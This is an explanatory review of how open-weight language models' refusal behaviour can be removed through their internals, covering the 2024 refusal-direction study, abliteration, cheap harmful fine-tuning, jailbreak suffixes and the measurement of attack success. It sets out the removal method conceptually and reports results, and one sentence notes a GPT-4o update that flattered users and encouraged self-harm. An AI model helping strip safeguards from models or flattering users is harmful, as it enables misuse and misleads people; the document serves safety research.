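# Attacks on open-weight AI models through their internal representations

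## How refusal is trained into a model and why open weights expose it

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies that turn these models into chat assistants train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Some companies offer closed models, which stay on the company's servers and which customers can use only through a service. Others publish open-weight models as files of trained parameters that anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter. Anyone with the file can also examine the model's internal activity as it runs, find the pattern of activity associated with refusal, and change it. This kind of attack works through the model's internal representations rather than the wording of a request.

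### From pretraining to refusal

Inside the model, simple processing units pass numbers to one another along connections, each with a strength called its weight. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, compared the weights to the knobs and dials of a machine. Training sets these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, divides training into two main stages. In pretraining, developers run an enormous amount of text through the network for weeks or months and adjust the weights until its predictions improve. The result, a base model, has learned grammar, chemistry and a good deal of law, but not how to behave in a conversation. Developers teach it that in post-training, which uses far less data. They show the model examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning), or reward the replies that people prefer and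 penalise the others (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

Refusal training is part of this later stage. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers tune chat models to be both helpful and harmless, so that they obey innocuous requests and refuse harmful ones.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether post-training changes which parts of a model's internal state matter for judging simple facts. The researchers gave a model a true statement and a false one, copied its internal state at one point from the first run into the second, and mapped where the copying flipped the model's verdict from false to true. The maps for Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training were almost the same, with correlations of 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. The internal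 trace of refusal, by contrast, differed between the two versions. The facts were simple ones, such as which country a city is in, so applying the result to dangerous know-how is an inference, though a natural one.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they started the base model's replies with a phrase of that sort, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, even though the base model had no refusal training. Its training text evidently contained enough human refusals for it to continue one that had already begun. When they compared the two models word by word, the predictions differed mostly in the first few words of a reply and were close after that.

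Their explanation is that nobody writes training examples in which a refusal comes halfway through a harmful answer, and that a model which always opens with a refusal is not penalised for what it would have written after a different opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the shallowness to how such models generate text. Each word depends on the words before it and tends to stay consistent with them. On either account, refusal training changes what a model writes much more than the information it holds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, repeats a description of this training as a behavioural "wrapper" around abilities that are still there.

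### Activations, directions and features

As a model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or piece of a word. Unlike the model's weights, the activations change with each text. Just as two numbers mark a point on a map, a list of several thousand marks a point in a space with too many dimensions to draw, and the same arithmetic works in both.

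If a model computed only two numbers for each film review, warm reviews might average (5, 2) and hostile ones (1, 2). Subtracting the hostile average from the warm one gives (4, 0), an arrow along the first number. The line containing that arrow is called a direction, and here it represents sentiment. A new review at (4, 7) is towards the warm end, whatever the second number means. In a real model, the direction combines thousands of numbers, and a text's position along it is the weighted sum *a·d* / |*d*|, where *a* is the text's activations and *d* is the arrow.

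*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found such a line in a range of real models, running from negative to positive sentiment. The researchers also erased it, so that the activations no longer varied along that line, and had the model classify sentences from a standard sentiment dataset. The model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Nearly half of that loss came from erasing the line at commas alone, because the models had stored the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation mark after it.

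The erasing matters because information that an analyst can read from a model's activations may not control the model's behaviour. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), researchers trained three code-writing models on harmful examples until the models overwhelmingly complied with harmful requests. A simple classifier fitted to the late-layer activations could still tell harmful requests from benign ones almost perfectly (a score above 0.97, where 1 is perfect sorting and 0.5 is guesswork). The researchers fitted a new classifier to each version of each model, so the result doesn't show whether the original safety mechanism survived in any form.

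A feature is a pattern in activations that analysts can tie to a recognisable concept. The sentiment direction is one example. Analysts have also found directions for truth, humour, language and topic, though the idea that models generally store concepts this way remains a widely held hypothesis, as Arditi and colleagues put it. Some analysts train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break activations down into many features at once. Activation steering means altering activations while the model runs to change what it writes. Refusal can also be steered, and Arditi and colleagues traced it to a direction of its own.

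### What each kind of access allows

All of this requires access to the model's activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrows a scale of access from software testing. With black-box access, people can only send inputs and see outputs; with grey-box access, they can see some of the internals; and with white-box access, they can see everything. The paper applies the scale to auditors, but it fits attackers just as well.

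| Access | What the holder can do | Attacks open to the holder in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Sending text | Write requests and read replies | Jailbreak prompts, including ones prepared on another model |
| Reading activations | Record the internal numbers for chosen texts | Searching for directions tied to refusal; using them to guide the choice of inputs |
| Changing weights | Edit or retrain the model, and alter activations as it runs | Harmful fine-tuning, deletion of directions, steering |

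The table's boundaries are not strict. Some developers of closed models sell a fine-tuning service, where the customer uploads examples and gets back an altered model without seeing its weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) accordingly lists fine-tuning on one's own data under grey-box access. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) therefore go slightly too far in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* when they write that attacks on weights and internal states apply exclusively to open-weight models. With a fine-tuning service, though, the developer can still inspect the examples and close the account.

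Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model has everything listed in the table, and no developer is monitoring what they do. External safeguards, which are filters that run beside a model and block harmful requests or replies, do not help much here because whoever runs the model decides whether to run the filters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls them trivial for such a user to disable.

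The same paper compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. Hosting sites can take a file down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misuse, but this doesn't remove copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it, and people who want to exploit the flaw have good reason to keep the old file.

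This access also has benefits. Outside researchers can test a model properly, small groups can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and a hospital or law firm can keep its data on its own machines.

### Two older routes

People were bypassing refusals well before anyone published a refusal direction. The oldest method is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. It may present the request as fiction, translate it into a language that is rare in the training data, or append a string of characters that a search program has found. A jailbreak only requires the ability to send the model text, and it does not change the model.

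Harmful fine-tuning changes the model by continuing its training on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. By the end of 2023, several groups had shown that this could be done cheaply. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen and Rogers-Smith (2023) spent less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model to about 1% on two sets of test requests, even though Meta had invested heavily in its safety training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) did much the same to a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, using ten harmful examples and OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, for less than twenty cents. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which reviews these studies, notes that fine-tuning can also remove safeguards from closed models, but that with public weights it is far cheaper and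 nobody can undo it.

Shallow refusal training would explain why so little fine-tuning was enough to undo it. When Qi and colleagues tracked a fine-tuning attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. The largest changes were in the first few words of the reply, where the refusal had been.

Developers have still not closed this route. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite, defines tampering as changes to a model's weights or internal representations. It ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models and found that the defences developers add during safety training were largely unsuccessful. In August, the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026), apparently about the same project, reported that the researchers could defeat the built-in safeguards of all 21 models.

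Refusal could therefore already be removed from open models before attacks on representations appeared. These attacks added a way to remove it without training the model or collecting harmful answers, and they showed something about where in the model refusal is located.

### Counting refusals and successes

Most of the evidence about these attacks is reported as a refusal rate or an attack success rate. The refusal rate is the percentage of harmful test requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the percentage that a judge counts as answered after an attack, so it depends heavily on the judge.

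Keyword matching, the judging method that takes the least compute, counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a listed phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and as a success otherwise. Arditi and colleagues used this method but also scored replies with a model trained to detect harmful content, because keyword matching does not measure whether a reply is harmful or even coherent.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, measured how far off the phrase list is. Five people rated 1,361 replies to forbidden requests, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of automatic judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching came out 0.48 too high on average. It even tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order from the human raters. The researchers' own judge, a language model with written instructions, was off by 0.01. It scores a reply as

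score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two are marks out of five, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores nothing, and so does a reply that declines nothing and contains nothing.

The problem has continued since that paper. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open-weight models and judged the results in several ways. An attack that translates requests into rare languages succeeded 96.0% of the time by keyword matching but 2.7% of the time by a model judge using the StrongREJECT criteria. The researchers read the 50 final replies from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Model judges also disagree with each other. An attack that wraps requests in science fiction scored 37.3% with the StrongREJECT judge and zero with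 a classifier trained on human preferences. Without human labels for the individual replies, nobody can say which score was more accurate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a case where changing the judge reversed the ranking of two closed models. Claude Haiku looked safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under fixed rules (24% against 40%) but much less safe under a model judge (64% against 36%).

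The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts, because many studies count a request as answered if any one of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack that works once in a hundred times therefore reaches about 60% with 90 attempts. Models can also answer harmful requests without any attack. Nguyen and colleagues put each of 50 plain harmful requests to a Llama 2 chat model a hundred times, and the model judge found at least one harmful answer for half of them.

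A model can stop refusing and still give useless answers. Suppose a developer trains a cookery assistant to decline all questions about bread, and someone then removes the refusals. The assistant declined all ten test questions about bread before the change and declines none afterwards, so keyword matching reports a success rate of 100%. A baker reads the ten replies and finds that only three are right. Four cheerfully restate the question, and three give an oven temperature that would burn the loaf. One of the cheerful replies says that bread is a joy to make and that the time depends on the oven. It gets 1 out of 5 for being specific and 3 out of 5 for being convincing, which gives a score of 0.25 on the StrongREJECT formula. The wrong temperatures are harder to catch, because a precise and confident error may score well unless the judge knows the right temperature.

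*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) avoided that difficulty much as the bread example does, by training models to refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, where anyone can check the answers. The attacks that overcame these refusals often made the models less accurate. Dombrowski and colleagues instead multiply the share of dangerous requests a model complies with by its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test of related knowledge. This method measures willingness and competence separately, but the product is only a proxy, since a model may do well on the test and still write poor instructions.

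Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, but this offers less protection as models become more capable. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreak prompts on Anthropic's models. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, while the much more capable Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%.

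## The 2024 study that traced refusal to one direction

The study that found refusal in a model's activations began as a search for a refusal "circuit", meaning the components that pass information to one another to produce a refusal. Andy Arditi and several colleagues carried out the search in the winter of 2023–24 while working in a training programme for AI safety researchers. They found the rough outlines of a circuit but learned little from it. Their preview post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, published in April 2024, two months before the paper, describes how they turned from components to features. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later called the new approach a fallback.

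The researchers hypothesized that many kinds of harmful requests produce the same intermediate feature, and that the model refuses when this feature is present. Requests for a phishing email and for bomb-making instructions share little vocabulary, but under this hypothesis both produce the same pattern of activations before the model writes its first word. If so, erasing the feature should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and inserting it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

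The post also speculates about why the circuit search had disappointing results. It argues that refusal develops exclusively in the later stage of training, which slightly adjusts existing mechanisms and builds little that is new. "Exclusively" is too strong, because Qi and colleagues got a base model to continue a refusal once someone had started it. The rest of the explanation fits their finding that refusal training is shallow.

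### Comparing average activations

The activations from a single request reflect its topic, language, length and other properties all at once, so nobody can tell from them alone which part relates to refusal. Arditi and colleagues therefore ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averaged the activations within each set, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Properties that vary in much the same way in both sets mostly cancel out. The result is an arrow from the typical harmless request to the typical harmful one, as with the film reviews.

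The subtraction cancels only what the two sets have in common. If every harmful request had been a command and every harmless one a question, the resulting direction would also have reflected the difference between commands and questions. The researchers took the harmful requests from other groups' collections for testing safeguards and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions, so both sets consisted of instructions. The sets still differed in at least two ways that averages alone cannot separate: the harmful requests mentioned something dangerous, and the model was about to refuse them.

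In the preview post, the researchers also applied principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of points is most spread out, to the same activations from harmful and harmless requests together. That line alone separated the two groups, and from a certain depth in the model it matched the arrow between their averages. The researchers call this strong evidence that refusal occupies a single line. That seems too strong, because two well-separated groups of points are usually most spread out along the line between them, whatever distinguishes the groups. The result also shows only that the activations contain information distinguishing the two kinds of request, so the researchers had to change the activations to find out whether the model used it.

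### Removing one component

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers, and the refusal direction was (0, 1). If a harmful request produced the activations (3, 4), its component along the refusal direction would be 4. Removing that component means subtracting 4 × (0, 1), which leaves (3, 0). The first number, which might represent the request's topic, does not change.

Another request, at (3, −1), also ends up at (3, 0). The later parts of the model used to receive different numbers for the two requests and now receive the same ones, but they otherwise compute as usual. Conversely, adding (0, 4) to a harmless request at (3, 0) gives the later parts of the model (3, 4), which is what a harmful request on the same topic would have produced.

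In a real model, the refusal direction doesn't line up with any single number in the model's internal state, so removing it changes most of the numbers slightly instead of setting one to zero. The model still loses only one dimension out of thousands, so its other abilities might be unaffected.

The researchers made this change while the models were running. They also showed that it can be built permanently into the weights, producing an ordinary model file that anyone can copy. The permanent version later became popular as "abliteration". The researchers argued that publishing the method added no new risk, since fine-tuning could already strip safeguards cheaply.

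### The two-sided test

The study covered 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set whose ten categories include fraud, malware, disinformation and privacy. The unaltered models refused nearly all of them. When the researchers removed the direction, the models refused far less often, and a separate model trained to detect harmful content classed many of the replies as unsafe.

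The researchers then added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless instructions. The models began to refuse these instructions, which they normally followed. In one example from the preview post, Gemma 7B was asked for five books about machine learning and replied that this would be "unethical and potentially harmful", because people can use machine learning for malicious purposes. Asked why gamification matters in education, it warned that gamification can be addictive. The model wrote an objection suited to each topic, not just a stock apology.

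Either result alone would have had other explanations. Refusals might have fallen only because the researchers had broken the model, since a model that writes gibberish does not refuse. Adding the direction might have caused refusals through a mechanism that plays no part in ordinary ones.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the logic of a closely related kind of experiment, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. Disrupting activations tests whether a behaviour needs them, while restoring them tests whether they are enough to bring the behaviour back. The paper uses small hypothetical circuits to show why neither result implies the other.

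A model might refuse only when a request is both dangerous and practical. Deleting its internal representation of danger would then end the refusals, but adding that representation to a request for a poem would not cause one. Another model might refuse whenever a request is either dangerous or illegal. Adding the representation of danger would then cause a refusal, but the model would still refuse illegal requests after that representation was deleted. Deletion can also have a misleadingly small effect, because other components of the network sometimes take over part of the work of a disabled one.

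The direction passed both tests in all 13 models. This supports the claim in the paper's title that refusal is "mediated" by the direction, meaning that a harmful request leads to a refusal through it. The evidence covers only requests like those in the test sets, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn against extending the results of such experiments to other kinds of prompt.

Some of this was already known. After a discussion in the comments, the group added a passage to the preview post distinguishing its contribution from earlier work. Zou and colleagues had shown in 2023 that adding a "harmfulness" direction made the model Vicuna 13B refuse harmless requests more often, by 8 percentage points. Rimsky and colleagues had extracted a refusal direction from multiple-choice answers. Steering along it changed which options a model chose, but steering against it did not get past refusals when the model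 wrote freely. Arditi and colleagues showed that removing the direction did get past refusals in freely written replies, in every model they tried. Nanda had thought it was standard wisdom that most concepts are single directions, and did not expect the paper to be a big deal. He has since written that he was wrong about that, and that he often meets people who believe the paper invented steering.

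Other groups have repeated the removal. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing the direction cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 68% to 20%, and the model still answered all the benign ones. The paper's attack success rate of 80% counts every harmful request that the model did not refuse as a success. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, removed the direction from four models and tested each on 200 harmful prompts. The attack success rate, scored by a trained judge, rose sharply in all four.

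### HarmBench and the system prompt

Arditi and colleagues also compared the permanent version of their change with existing jailbreaks on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests with its own automatic judge. For Llama-2 7B, the result depended heavily on whether the model was given Meta's default system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation. These include instructions to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content. The altered model's attack success rate was 22.6% with the system prompt and 79.9% without it.

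The likely explanation is that the altered model had lost most of its trained tendency to refuse but could still follow a written instruction not to help. If that is right, removing the direction takes away a model's habit of declining without being told to, but leaves its ability to decline.

The higher figure matters more for open-weight models, because whoever runs the model writes the system prompt and can leave it out. The lower figure would be relevant if a company hosted an altered model with a system prompt that customers could not change. The gap is also a reason to be cautious when comparing attack success rates between studies, since the figure more than tripled here even though the weights, requests and judge were the same.

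### Effects on other abilities

Arditi and colleagues tested whether removing the direction had damaged the models more generally. Most models scored almost the same as before on standard tests of academic knowledge, science questions and arithmetic word problems, so they had not stopped refusing because they could no longer write coherently.

The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a false belief, on which scores fell consistently. The authors point out that its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse, and that another group had seen a similar fall after removing safeguards by fine-tuning. The altered models may have become less truthful in general. Alternatively, because answering such questions correctly often involves rejecting their premise, removing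 the direction may have weakened that response along with refusal. The total score can't distinguish between these explanations.

There is also some evidence that the removal itself can do damage. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) mention in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* that performance dropped significantly in their early small-scale experiments when they set the position on the refusal direction to zero. Zero may not be a neutral value. If harmless requests in the toy model usually sat at (3, 1), the model would seldom have encountered (3, 0) in training.

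Test scores also don't measure what a model is inclined to do. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) looked for changes in inclination by comparing two newer models, one from the Gemma family and one from the Qwen family, with their abliterated copies. Each model played the research director of an investment fund, read the same analysts' briefs and the same debate, and predicted whether a share would go up or down in the coming week. Each made 5,400 predictions, five per week for each of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks. The original models never refused the task, so removing only refusal should not have changed the predictions.

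The abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Fafuła had registered this hypothesis before collecting the data. Both altered models also used fewer words of doubt when they had to state a truth that counted against their own prediction. Stated confidence fell very slightly in Gemma but rose by 0.109 in Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1. No version of the models beat simply holding the shares.

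It is hard to say how much of the shift comes from removing refusal. Fafuła tested only one altered copy per family, both from the same third-party producer, and did not test a copy with an unrelated direction removed. Any edit of that size might make a model more optimistic. Altered files can also differ from the originals in other ways. Fafuła had to discard one full run because the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions. Still, both altered models behaved differently from the originals on a task unrelated to refusal, and ordinary test scores would not have revealed the difference.

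### A suffix that weakened the same direction

Arditi and colleagues also looked at whether a jailbreak prompt acts on the refusal direction. They chose an adversarial suffix, a nonsensical-looking string found by an algorithm. When they added it to many different harmful requests, Qwen 1.8B, the smallest model in the study, complied.

The researchers measured the position of these requests on the refusal direction when they were given alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random string. The position was high for the requests alone and with the random string, but fell to around the level of harmless requests with the adversarial suffix.

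They also examined the model's attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. The heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction draw largely on the words of the request. When the suffix was present, these heads drew on it instead, so less information about the request's harmfulness reached the place where refusal forms.

This finding connected two kinds of attack that had seemed unrelated. Deleting the refusal direction requires a downloaded copy of the model, while adding a strange string to a prompt requires only the ability to type, but in this case both weakened the same internal signal. If other jailbreaks do the same, developers could train a model to withstand one internal change instead of blocking prompts one by one. However, the finding came from a single suffix on a single small model, and it did not establish that the model complied because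 the signal fell.

Using 400 harmful requests, Yu and colleagues tested three models against four kinds of attack: a search for suffixes, two methods in which a program repeatedly revises the prompt, and a fixed set of templates written by people. For the prompts that succeeded, they compared the model's activations with those from the original requests. All four kinds of attack had shifted the activations in roughly the opposite direction to refusal. The researchers then ran the successful prompts again while holding the refusal signal at its usual level for harmful requests. Most of the attacks stopped working, and the quality of the models' writing did not decline.

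So these attacks depended on a weakened refusal signal, but they may also have had other effects. Adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse even a request for a reading list, so keeping the signal high could easily hide anything else a jailbreak does. Coalson and Hong measured how closely activations aligned with the refusal direction under six kinds of jailbreak. The alignment dropped substantially under all of them, by as much as 83%, but they did not test whether the drop caused the jailbreaks to work.

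### What the authors left open

The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of adding or removing the direction. The authors chose the name for convenience and made no claim about what the direction represents. They thought it might represent harm, danger, or nothing that a person would recognise as a concept. Gemma's objection to gamification could suggest that the model had come to treat the subject as harmful, but a model steered into refusing may also just produce the sort of reason that usually follows a refusal. Later experiments in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* support the second explanation, because models steered along the refusal direction generally still answered "No" when asked whether the harmless request could cause harm.

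The study does not explain how the words of a request determine the model's position along this direction, or how that position leads to the words of a refusal. It also does not show that there is only one such direction. The researchers found theirs with a very simple method and thought a better one might exist. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) have since challenged the idea of a single direction, and the latter reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal. These findings are compatible with the removal results, because removing one direction could stop a model from refusing even if others contribute to refusal. Coalson and Hong argue that this is true of current models, whose other features do not keep them refusing once this direction is removed.

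The authors also did not test proprietary models, and could not have run the same experiment on one through an ordinary customer account. The largest open-weight model they tested had 72 billion parameters, and they wrote that they were not certain the result would hold for future models, which would be larger and might be trained differently.

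## Whether refusal removal works on larger and newer models

Since the 2024 study, developers have published open-weight models more than ten times the size of any it covered and have changed their training methods. Two studies have since examined whether refusal removal still works. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) compared models of very different sizes, while *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer releases from the same families. Removal worked on some of the largest and newest models but had little effect on others, and neither size nor release date explains the difference.

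### Models from 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters

Hadetskyi and colleagues edited 24 open-weight models from ten developers. They aimed for a narrower change than the 2024 result, wanting a model that answers cybersecurity requests but still refuses other harmful ones. All three researchers work for Cracken AI, an offensive-security company, and they write that the project grew out of a "practical need" for a model to help with authorised hacking. They therefore had a commercial interest in finding that selective removal works.

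They used the same procedure on every model and counted refusals of 360 harmful requests drawn from public test sets. On average, refusals of cybercrime requests fell by 15.5 percentage points and refusals of misinformation requests fell by 22.3 points, although the edit did not target misinformation. The researchers classed twelve of the models as highly susceptible, seven as partly susceptible and five as resistant. Some models lost refusals across every subject, and a few hardly changed.

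A model's size did not predict how many points it lost. A model with 1 trillion parameters lost up to 22.8 points, while one with 123 billion lost none. Two models from the same family, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, lost 38.9 and 1.4 points respectively.

The three classes are rough. A model that seldom refused before the edit can show only a small drop in refusals, so a small drop can reflect a low starting rate as easily as robustness. The paper also describes one model as fully resistant in its text but lists it as partly susceptible in its inventory. More importantly, "resistant" means resistant only to this paper's edit, which has one specific aim. The authors acknowledge that other tools can remove refusals from at least some of the resistant models, though these tools do so on all subjects at once.

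### The two results for Kimi K2

The paper's main example is Kimi K2, a model with 1 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Editing the model lowered its refusal rate for cybersecurity requests from 100% to 7% on the paper's own test and from 88% to 51% on the public test sets.

The authors offer a likely explanation. They noticed that an edited model complies less readily the more a request differs from those used to prepare the edit. They compare this to overfitting, where a system learns its examples too closely. Their preparation examples leaned towards hacking competitions. If their own test leans the same way, it measures the edit on the kind of request where the edit works best. The public sets contain cybercrime requests that other groups wrote for other purposes, so the public figure is probably the better guide to how the edited model would treat an unfamiliar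 request.

The claim that the edit spared other subjects calls for the same caution. The edit affected cybersecurity, its target, the most, but it also weakened refusals on other subjects. On the paper's own test, the edited model still refused every request for explicit content, but there were only 16 of these. Refusals fell from 100% to 75% for requests about violence and from 100% to 44% for those about violating privacy. The paper describes a thirteenfold selectivity, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 93 points for cybersecurity and 56 for privacy. On the public sets, refusals fell by 37 points for cybercrime and 24 for misinformation.

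Both figures come from keyword matching with the same list of 31 patterns. The list therefore probably doesn't account for most of the gap between the tests, unless it suited the replies to one test better. Neither figure directly measures how many replies were harmful, since a reply can avoid the listed phrases without being a harmful answer.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026), which tested jailbreak prompts on four generations of Google's Gemma models, shows how much the measure of attack success matters. Between 34% and 69% of the attacks avoided a refusal, depending on the generation, but a model judge found harmful content in only 12% to 34% of the replies. The first version of the paper reported the higher figures as attack success rates, and Mitra corrected this in November.

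Phrase lists can also count too many refusals. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) found that its phrase list counted stock disclaimers in ordinary answers as refusals. Young compared a phrase list with a model judge on 42 edited models. When the list was applied only to the opening of each reply, the two methods' average refusal rates differed by 0.5 points. The difference for individual models averaged 7.0 points, but the list gave higher rates for some models and lower rates for others, so the differences largely cancelled out. When the list was applied to the whole reply, its refusal rate was 8.4 points higher than the judge's, mainly because long answers often include a warning near the end.

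Phrase matching can still be useful. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) compared several scoring methods with human labels on replies from HarmBench. Phrase matching reached an F1 score of 0.74, where 1 means no missed successes and no false ones, while the paper's own, much more elaborate method scored between 0.54 and 0.79. But a phrase list that works well on one set of replies may work badly on another, so a headline figure like 7% needs support from a second scoring method.

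### Five pairs of older and newer releases

The developer of a newer editing method wrote that direction-based removal "tends to be woefully inadequate" on the latest models, and Young set out to test this claim. The developer had an interest in it being true because his method does not rely on a refusal direction.

Young took an older and a newer release from each of four model families, plus a pair of smaller models, and edited all ten with several direction-based methods and with the newer method. He then gave the edited models 972 harmful requests that he had not used to prepare the edits. WildGuard, a model trained to recognise refusals and harmful content, judged the replies. Young counted removal as harder on the newer model of a pair if it still refused more of these requests than the older one after editing.

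After direction-based removal, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 point below to 37 points above those of their predecessors. After the other kind of edit, the range was 26 points below to 34 points above. In each of the four larger pairs, at least one edit left the newer model refusing no more often than its predecessor.

In the four larger pairs, the newer models kept an average of 12.8 points more refusal after direction-based removal. The 95% interval runs from −13.9 to +39.5, so the result is compatible with removal becoming either easier or much harder. Most of the average comes from one family, OLMo, whose newer model kept 36.9 points more. The other three pairs average less than 5 points.

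The OLMo result is the best evidence for the developer's claim. The two unedited models refused almost equally often (83.2% and 84.1%), so a higher starting rate doesn't explain the newer model's result. However, after the other kind of edit, the newer model refused 2.5 percentage points less often than its predecessor. It had become harder to change by removing directions, but not by every kind of edit.

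In three of the five pairs, the newer model refused more requests before any editing, by 13 to 18 percentage points. This higher starting point can make removal look harder than it is. In one pair, the unedited older model refused 55.7% of the requests and the unedited newer model refused 73.6%. After direction-based removal, they refused 14.5% and 13.2% on average, so the edits reduced refusals more in the newer model.

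As with Kimi K2, some results depended on where the requests came from. Young compiled 200 of the 972 requests himself from public collections of requests for malicious code. On these, the newer Gemma model kept 49.3 points more refusal than the older one after direction-based removal. On the other 772, which came from four standard test sets, it kept 6.8 points less. Overall, the newer model kept 4.7 points more, but this figure averages two opposite results, and a different mix of requests could have reversed it.

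Even a consistent difference within the pairs would not have shown that later safety training caused it, because the newer models also differ from the older ones in size, architecture and training data, and most of the newer ones can process images.

Mitra's results for jailbreak prompts are similarly uneven. The attack success rate was 21.3% for the first Gemma generation, 19.0% for the second, 33.7% for the third and 12.3% for the fourth. Mitra ran the jailbreak search three times per model, and all three results for the third generation were higher than any for the second or fourth. But with three runs per model, even complete separation between two models would arise by chance one time in ten (2 of the 20 ways to split six results into two groups of three).

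### What the few runs and the fixed search leave open

Young's edits came from a partly random automated search, so repeating the search gives a somewhat different model. He ran it once per edit on the larger models and twice per edit on the smaller pair. On the smaller pair, the second run changed the refusal rate by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. In one case, it eliminated a 14.2-point difference between the older and newer models.

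Young estimated from these repeats that a single refusal rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 9.2 points. A comparison between two models includes this variation twice, so the standard deviation of the difference is √2 times as large, or about 13 points. Only 5 of the 16 comparisons in the larger pairs passed his test of differing by more than twice that, about 26 points. This result assumes that large models vary between runs as much as small ones do. If the variation shrinks as refusal rates approach 0% or 100%, which is just as plausible on his data, only one of the 16 passes. For the averages over all direction-based edits, the OLMo increase was the only one in the larger pairs to pass under both assumptions, and it fails if the variation is at the high end of his estimate.

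The search also had a fixed number of attempts and a limit on how far the edited model's outputs could drift from the original's, so a more persistent attacker might remove more refusals. Young tested eight altered copies that other people had published. Four of them refused less often than his best version of the same model, in one case at a rate of 1.4% compared with 14.0% for his. His figures are therefore an upper limit on the refusal that would remain after a determined attempt.

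A failed edit can likewise make a model look more robust than it is. After one direction-based edit, a newer model still refused about 90% of the requests, as it had before, but the other kind of edit removed nearly all of its refusals.

No person checked the labels from WildGuard, the judge model. WildGuard and the OLMo models come from the same developer and their training data overlap, which could have affected the study's clearest result, the OLMo difference. With a second judge from another developer, that difference was 32.3 points instead of 36.9, so the finding does not depend on WildGuard alone.

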